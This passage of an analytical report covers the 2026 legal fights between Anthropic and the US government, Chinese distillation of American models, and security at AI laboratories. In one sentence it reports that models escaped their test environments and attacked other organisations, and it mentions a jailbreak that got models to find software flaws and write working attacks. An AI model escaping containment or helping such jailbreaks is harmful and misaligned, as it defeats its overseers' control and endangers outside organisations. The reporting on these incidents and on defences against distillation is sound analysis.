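Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose its suppliers and end its contracts lawfully. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. Trump's order failed because of its motive and the lack of a hearing, so a president who gave a more ordinary reason and followed the procedure might well succeed.

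The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon under the other statute, section 4713, when it refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

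On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what the law means by a supply-chain risk.

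| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Temporary ruling | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Left the designation in place, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No |
| What followed | The government's appeal against the March ruling was still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

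Lin and Katsas disagree mainly about what a supplier has to do before the Pentagon can call it a risk. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model and found none. For Katsas, it was enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared the model would fail when soldiers needed it. On Katsas's view, a company can be labeled a risk for stating its limits openly and keeping to them.

Anthropic disputes this point in its petition for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to hear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably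 agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Congress may settle the question first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill, as it stood in late July, would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms.

#### How the other firms responded

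The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over the company's principles created an opening for OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. On the day of the lawsuit, employees of OpenAI and Google asked the California court for permission to file a brief in their personal capacities, and they also filed one supporting Anthropic in Washington. Technology trade groups also supported Anthropic because their members feared the same treatment. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected again in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), after the September ruling. The Washington court's docket lists more than a dozen outside briefs for Anthropic and one,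 Thayer's, for the government.

The contract mattered more to the Pentagon than the briefs did. Hegseth could do without Claude because other companies could supply comparable models. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June 2026. The Pentagon planned to complete the move by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. If Anthropic had been the only American frontier developer, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms, try using the DPA or go without a frontier model.

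Competition also limited the ban's effects, since customers of Anthropic's rivals could keep their suppliers, but more than 100 of Anthropic's own corporate clients contacted it with worries about the ban. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company's value nevertheless roughly quadrupled between February and November. This doesn't prove that the measures would have been harmless, since Lin had suspended most of them within a month.

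The government showed that it could ban its own use of a private model, but it failed, at least in the California court, to extend that ban to its contractors' private business. Anthropic kept both restrictions despite threats from the president and the defence secretary, so the Pentagon could get the terms it wanted only from a company willing to sell on those terms.

The government also did not act as a single owner of a national asset would. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA began using it in April, while Lin's suspension was in force, according to news reports Lin cites. Amodei discussed further cooperation with senior White House officials on 17 April.

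### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Eight weeks later a different department cut off nearly everyone's access to Mythos. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

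The warning reportedly came from another American company. It told senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. With it, a user could get the models to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them.

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It also said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. American hospitals, banks and programmers lost access too, although the order covered only foreigners.

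The tip-off shows one way rivalry can help the government find dangerous flaws. Companies study each other's products closely and may notice a flaw before a government tester does. But they also gain if officials take a competitor's product off the market, so an official who gets such a tip needs an independent way to check it, preferably before signing an order.

#### The legal grounds

Commerce gave two grounds for the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

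The department had never applied these rules to an AI model in this way. The Biden administration issued a regulation covering model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The letter covered the model itself and treated a foreigner's use of it over the internet as an export, so a Canadian who typed a question into Fable 5 would be receiving controlled American technology, even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

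The Commerce Department's advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the opposite view. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website when the letter went out.

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the power to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that Congress thinks Commerce doesn't have that power yet. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that is merely in doubt.

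Another objection concerns the word "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The drawings for a missile engine are technology because an engineer needs them to build the engine. Commerce's letter didn't say what anyone would need Fable 5 to build.

The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with its purpose. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in every country. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for this. The best defence is that a Chinese intelligence officer could easily reach an online service through a third country, for example by opening an account through a firm in Toronto. But the same officer could go through a firm in Texas, which would have kept its access under the order.

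Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the order, partly on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government may not have expected a customer to sue. Anthropic had to keep working with Commerce to get its models back, so it might have been reluctant to bring a case.

#### The government's reasons

The government could cite a real danger. The most capable models can attack computer systems, and Mayer Brown, despite its doubts about the law, accepts that publicly known facts support the fear that foreign military intelligence would want them. Speed matters in such a case, and a public rule takes months to write. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, going 18 days without two models did little harm by comparison.

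It is hard to tell whether it was that serious, because Commerce didn't publish the order or its reasons. In its article, Just Security could offer only an informed guess about the legal basis. It said Commerce often sends such letters about weapons of mass destruction, but this one turned out to concern military intelligence. A developer that wanted to avoid a similar order couldn't have known what to fix.

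Just Security also asks why Commerce acted only against Anthropic. If other models had the same weaknesses, as Anthropic said, a rule for all of them would have protected the public better. Some observers suspected the administration was punishing the company again after its dispute with the Pentagon. The sequence of events makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it, and officials who wanted to hurt the company would probably have kept the order in force longer.

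The order was a sharp change of course. In May 2025 the same department had announced that it would withdraw Biden's AI export rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Just Security suggests that an administration opposed to general safety rules has few tools in an emergency except private orders to individual companies.

#### Exemptions and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5.

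The model for selected customers therefore came back before the model for the general public. This sequence makes more sense if Commerce's real worry was Fable's anonymous users, because only the safeguards prevent them from misusing it.

Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

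This was Washington's strongest use of its power to stop a model's use. One letter took two products offline worldwide, without a hearing, a vote or a public explanation. For two weeks, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models they had helped build, unless the company got them a licence. A longer order of that kind would slow the developer's research and could reduce the country's lead, which the order was meant to protect.

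The exemptions of 26 June went slightly further than stopping. For four days the US government decided which organisations could use Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5. This resembles the power to direct a company, but it extended only to the choice of customers. Officials had that choice because they had first cut off everyone's access, and they couldn't have made Anthropic offer the model to a customer it didn't want. The order gave the government no copy of the model and no right to deliver one.

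### The voluntary system

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Mayer Brown describes it as a mechanism for companies and the government to work together voluntarily on the release of frontier models. In the order, Trump also praised his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers.

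Voluntary reviews at the Commerce Department were already well established. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the department's testing office, now CAISI, examine major new models before and after release. By July 2026 CAISI was publishing results for Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. In one way this gives officials a better view than Biden's reporting rule did, because testers can ask a model anything instead of relying on what a company chooses to emphasise in a report. But companies decide which models to submit, and officials can't test a model they don't know exists.

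Anthropic kept sharing information with the government while suing it and in open conflict with the Pentagon. It briefed senior officials at several other agencies on Mythos, its newest model, before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. It had commercial reasons to do so, because a surprised government is more likely to overreact. These briefings suggest that the government's power to see what a firm has built can survive considerable hostility between them.

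Another developer cooperated more visibly on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. It had shown its next models to the government in advance. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The company called this a "short-term step" and said it expected a broader release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

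The government thus got a staged release without issuing an order. It is hard to say how voluntary this was. The company may have agreed with the officials about the risk, or wanted good relations with a large customer. But it made its announcement two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline, and its lawyers would have known about that. A private letter to one company can also influence other companies that hear about it.

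This kind of influence depends on the threat remaining credible. Emil Michael has also threatened export controls, and the government showed in June that it can impose them within a day. Doubts about their legality matter less in such a negotiation than in court. A developer that expected to win its case after six months might still give in, because its model would be out of date by then.

Competition makes a voluntary system harder to maintain. If one developer delays a release by a month at the government's request and its competitors don't, it can lose customers to them. An agreement would solve this if every leading company accepted the same delay. The White House reached an accord on 29 September 2026, but not every developer signed it, so those that waited could still lose customers.

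Under the voluntary system, the government has seen unreleased models and slowed at least one release, both with the developer's consent. It has also influenced who gets a model first. But it does not possess the models. CAISI's testers work with closed models through access that the developer grants and can withdraw, so they have nothing that a president could pass on to an ally.

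## How the lead leaks, and what competition adds

Some of what American frontier models can do reaches China, even though the US government has no copy of one to give away. In the best-documented route, Chinese developers use American models through fraudulent accounts and train their own models on the answers. Employees also take know-how with them when they leave, and a foreign spy could copy a model's weights.

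A country with only one frontier developer would have leaks too, since that developer would also sell its models, lose employees and attract spies. Competition is responsible only for the leakage it adds.

### Copying models through their answers

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is a normal part of AI development. American firms distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a leak when a foreign company secretly distills a model it has no right to use. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

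In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest answers, and Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, as Just Security recounts.

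The campaigns grew after that. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and Moonshot more than 23 million. Together, these are over ten times the February total, though Anthropic may also have become better at spotting such traffic. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. An earlier figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, covers part of the same period, so it can't be added to the 151 million.

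Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers, and used it to train three versions of its Qwen model. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, to help build training environments and study new model designs. Counting copied answers leaves out this research help, which may last longer because it improves the developer as well as one model.

Moonshot went further and sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, but they were reading Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with selected users.

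This forwarding also sent secrets the other way, to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company exposed working passwords from several major firms. DeepSeek passed on data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry.

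The forwarding also makes Chinese models harder to test, because a tester who sends requests to a company's servers can't be sure which model replies. American and British government testers assessed Kimi K3 in July while Moonshot was still hosting it. There is no sign that Moonshot forwarded their requests, and anyone can now repeat the tests with the published weights.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller operation against the company's own models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the campaign on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Moonshot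 had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the late-July prompts came too late for that model, but they could have helped with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

The government made its broadest accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, names six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

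| Accuser, 2026 | Accused | Scale | Stated grounds for the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | 150,000 exchanges | Account data traced to specific researchers |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | 3.4 million exchanges | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | 13 million exchanges | Account data, and timing that fitted its product plans |
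| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges, May to July | "High confidence" |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 23 million exchanges, May to July | "High confidence" |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts in two days | No technical evidence published |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Billions of tokens | The agencies' own assessment |

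### How far to trust the accusations

Chinese developers almost certainly distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic's February account is the best evidence because it explains how the company identified each culprit, and in some cases other firms had seen the same people on their own systems. But outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic also supports strict limits on chip exports to China and presents distillation as a reason to keep them, so it has both a political and a commercial interest in making the accusation.

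The official accusations are harder to assess. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. He didn't explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. The three agencies repeated the charge in September. It fits Anthropic's statement that one distillation campaign had used a Fable or Mythos model.

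The agencies' lists also contain errors. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, but they suggest that the details are unreliable.

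The Chinese government rejects all of these accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson says the Americans have no evidence and apply a double standard, because many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Many may well have done so, but training on an open-weight model whose licence allows it is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

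The spokesperson also points to how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably as a sign that Chinese companies do their own work. But copying can also be quick. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

#### How much a copier gains

DeepSeek's research suggests that a fairly small number of examples can help a lot. In January 2025 the company trained several small open-weight models, including versions of Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1. The models became much better at mathematics and programming. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude are almost 190 times as many. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation produces large gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

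But a small model has more to learn from a teacher than a model already close to the frontier, so these experiments probably overstate what Alibaba gained per exchange.

Moonshot also had very little time to collect Fable 5's answers before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable 5 was new in June, and the Commerce Department's export order took it offline from 12 June until the end of the month. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for weights), and a model of that size normally takes months to train. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stage of training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools, but Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable 5 existed. It could have used older American models in those months.

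### What competition for customers adds

A company can start copying a model only once it is on sale, so each month by which competition brings the release forward shortens the lead by a month, at least in abilities that a model can pick up from another's answers. Suppose an American firm finishes a model on 1 January and a Chinese company needs three months after the release to copy its main abilities. If the firm waits until 1 April to release the model, the copy is ready on 1 July and the lead in those abilities is six months. If a rival's launch pushes the firm to release on 1 February, the copy is ready on 1 May and the lead is four months.

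Competition seems to make firms release models sooner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each launched a leading model between September and November 2026, and a firm that had held its model back would have been selling an outdated product. Firms do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Wide access matters as much as early access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations can use, and all the campaigns it found targeted models on general sale. This is good evidence that restricting access keeps copiers out, though Anthropic could have missed a careful attempt. The protection is also incomplete, because Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If Anthropic had sold neither, OpenAI and Google would have been willing to serve its customers.

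Copiers often gained access through offers meant to attract customers. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often. Companies make access easy for students and start-ups partly because these users may become large customers later. Chinese developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Customers like flat monthly prices, but such prices also give a discount to anyone who uses the model constantly.

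Having several American sellers also lets a copier choose which models to learn from. The agencies' list for Moonshot has 18 entries from four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. If one firm's model is best at programming and another's at mathematics, a Chinese developer can learn each skill from the stronger model. It can also switch suppliers when one of them bans its accounts. A ban would be more of an obstacle if the United States had only one developer.

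Competition can also weaken the defences. The agencies advise firms to change their answers slightly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. If a firm wrongly suspects a paying customer, that customer gets a worse answer and can switch to a competitor the same day. Stricter identity checks can also drive customers to competitors.

But a single national developer would still have to sell its model. Frontier developers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and they can't pay for it by serving a few trusted partners. Distillation also reduces the firms' sales, because cheaper copies compete with their products, so they have a stronger commercial reason to fight it than to prepare for espionage that might never happen. Selling to the public creates this leak, though rivalry probably makes it faster and harder to close.

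### People who change jobs

An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Meta takes know-how along, and the law can do little about what the engineer remembers. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory and offered some of them very high pay. Such moves reduce the home margin, because the second American firm catches up with the first. The national lead stays the same at first, since the best American developer is still as far ahead of the best Chinese one. It might grow if the second firm combines its rival's methods with its own, though spies could then steal the rival's methods from either firm.

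The trade-secret suits between American companies mostly concern the home margin. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI itself, alleging that the company had hired away xAI's staff to get its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. If xAI's allegations were true, OpenAI would have gained on xAI without any benefit to China.

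The clearest case of secrets taken for use in China is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, one of which Ding had founded. The files described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, but didn't contain the weights of a frontier model.

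Rivalry between American firms seems to have had little to do with the Ding case. Ding wasn't moving to a competitor in California, and Google would have had the same files to protect even if OpenAI had never existed.

People also move to China legally. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left for ByteDance in 2025 to lead research on its models, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, where he became chief scientist. Both companies could benefit from the researchers' experience at American laboratories without stealing any files. A researcher who knows which expensive experiments failed can save a new employer from repeating them.

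Competition probably reduces this kind of loss. When several American firms bid for the same researcher, they drive up pay and make foreign offers less attractive. A researcher who falls out with a manager at Anthropic can go to Google and stay in the country. If all frontier work took place in one national project, the same person would have to stay on the project, leave the field or go abroad.

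Spies can also apply for jobs. According to Constantin, Anthropic states in its prospectus that people have applied there under false identities and that it expects more to try. It also warns that governments and competitors may pressure employees after they join. A firm hiring quickly to keep up with rivals has less time to check each applicant, though there is no public evidence that anyone has obtained a model this way.

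### Security inside the firms

Stealing a model's weights would give a copier the whole model rather than the partial abilities it gets from distillation, and the stolen copy would lack most of the safeguards, which run on the developer's servers. No theft of frontier weights is publicly known. Experts often judge whether a firm could prevent one by using a five-level security scale that the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a firm can probably stop.

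| Rand security level | Attackers that the firm can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The ordinary operations of the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

Protection against a state like China begins at security Level 4. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below Level 3, according to assessments that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 (summarised in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, says they are "not even fully" at Level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers with advanced techniques.

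The report appeared just as the two companies' work on breaking some encryption standards became public. A spy who copied one of their unreleased models might now get a tool for reading other countries' secrets.

Rosen says that to reach a higher level, a firm would have to cut its systems off from outside networks, control its suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive work. These measures can slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule for every leading firm would keep any one of them from falling behind its American rivals, but the country could still lose some time against China.

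#### The warnings at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that rivalry weakens security comes from OpenAI's own staff. Five people told Reuters that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some employees became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

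The employees worried most about how much any one person at OpenAI could see. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which are commercial services. The employees argued that a foreign government could get sensitive information fairly easily.

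OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that the code store does not contain the model weights. It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. According to one of the sources, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to it in August 2026. If the weights were well protected throughout, the main danger was to algorithmic secrets, which stay useful for longer than any one model.

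Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, directly blames competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's most dangerous adversaries. These are the impressions of people who lost an internal argument, and managers may have had undisclosed reasons. A company without rivals can also neglect security, because protection costs money and nobody notices an attack that fails.

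The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar conflict. Two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. Models later escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. These were containment failures rather than thefts, but pressure to meet a release date could weaken protection against both.

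Anthropic's rating suggests that leaders' personal attitudes aren't the full explanation. Its leaders talk about the dangers of AI more than almost anyone in the industry, yet the assessments put it in the same range as OpenAI. Competition probably affects cautious firms too, and Level 4 is probably very hard for any fast-growing company to reach.

#### The recording device

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in a conference room that executives used. According to AsiaOne's account of the court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Also according to the filing, a member of the Saudi royal family was in regular contact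 with the engineer and wanted to recruit them for a new AI company.

These are all still allegations. The reported accusations don't include stealing model weights, and a royal's interest in hiring someone doesn't prove that the Saudi state ordered the recording. The device could have served a government, a business deal or the engineer's own plans. OpenAI found the device and cites its recent actions as proof that its security programme works.

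DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers think the case shows AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access. The internal AI tool supports this view, because an assistant that can search a company's documents helps a disloyal employee as readily as a loyal one. Firms racing to automate their own work are likely to install such tools early.

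The case also shows that China isn't the only country with an interest in American AI. A leak to Saudi Arabia wouldn't change the measured lead over China unless the secrets then reached China. But it would weaken the US government's bargaining position if it planned to offer Saudi Arabia the same technology in return for something.

### Models that firms give away

When an American firm publishes a model's weights, any foreign developer can download them. This usually isn't leakage, because the firm intends it and the government approves. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House defended open-weight models in the same week in July that it accused Moonshot of theft. Kratsios called legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and more efficient models, vital to open innovation.

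It is sometimes unclear whether distillation is illicit. The agencies' list of American models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Anyone can use that model without a fraudulent account, and its licence allows almost any use.

Competition encourages such releases, mainly from firms that aren't in first place. A company with the best model can charge for it, while one that is behind may gain more by letting thousands of outside programmers build on its work. Meta followed this strategy with Llama for years. Amazon, which released Ergo, sells cloud computing and can profit when customers run a free model on its servers.

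These releases probably did little to reduce the United States' current lead. Ergo was further behind the best closed models than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, so Chinese developers would learn little from it about reaching the frontier. Earlier Llama models were more useful to China because they were closer to the best of their time and Chinese developers had fewer strong models of their own. If a leading American firm published its best model to hurt a rival, the national lead in that model's abilities would disappear within days.

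American companies benefit from China's open models too. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off access to these models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. A start-up that saves money by using Moonshot's Kimi doesn't move the American frontier forward, but an American AI developer can learn from Moonshot's work by studying Kimi's published weights.

### Secrecy and shared warnings

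Competition at home can make a firm more secretive, which also makes its secrets harder for foreigners to get. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek later went to great trouble to extract this kind of material from Claude. OpenAI was probably as concerned about Google and Anthropic as about any Chinese company, but hiding the reasoning made copying harder for all of them.

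The firms have also tightened office security and brought in former FBI and CIA officials. Constantin reports that OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, the building that houses the leading AI researchers is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

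It is hard to say how much of firms' effort to protect their secrets is due to competitors and how much to foreign governments, because measures such as locked doors work against both. But American competitors usually get know-how by hiring people and rarely break into data centres, so a firm that worried only about them would spend too little on stopping a state's hackers.

Rivals can also cooperate against a common problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities.

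This cooperation partly offsets a disadvantage of having several firms. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers spread their requests over many suppliers so that no single one sees the whole campaign. A country with one developer would have all the evidence in one set of records, and three firms can come close to that if they compare what they see. A single warning can also help against several copiers. For example, some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

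The firms have good reason to help one another here. A cheap Chinese model trained on Claude takes customers from OpenAI as well as from Anthropic, so OpenAI gains little when Anthropic is copied. But warnings help only if they arrive in time. According to Johnson, the flaw that copiers exploited in OpenAI's models in July also existed in other companies' models. OpenAI shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, but it didn't publish its account until 30 September. If the other firms heard about the flaw only then, they left it open for two months longer than necessary.

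### Leaks and independent progress

Chinese models could have come this close to American ones without any leaks. China trains many of the world's best AI researchers, and its companies have published methods that American developers study. DeepSeek, for instance, explained in its R1 paper how to teach a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. A month gained through a Chinese company's own research shortens the American lead as much as a month gained by copying, but better security at American AI companies would prevent only the copying.

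Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation and how much from other sources. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The size is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. Chan told Congress that distillation explains only part of why Chinese companies are so close behind, which seems a more careful judgement. To settle the question, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results.

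Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks roughly four months after Mythos 5 appeared. Moonshot may have developed the skill independently or gained it by distilling an Anthropic model, and the evidence fits either explanation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models, which suggests independent development. But Moonshot had access to Fable 5, the version on public sale, and Anthropic's research found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with both.

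Computing power further complicates the division. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained models on GB300 servers, which contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that it had either acquired them recently or used them through Thailand. If this is true, Moonshot's engineers may have done original work on American hardware that export controls were supposed to keep from them. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not have stopped that, because the chips come from Nvidia and reach China through dealers and data centres that none of the three controls.

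## Other cases of states pooling, taking or sharing private technology

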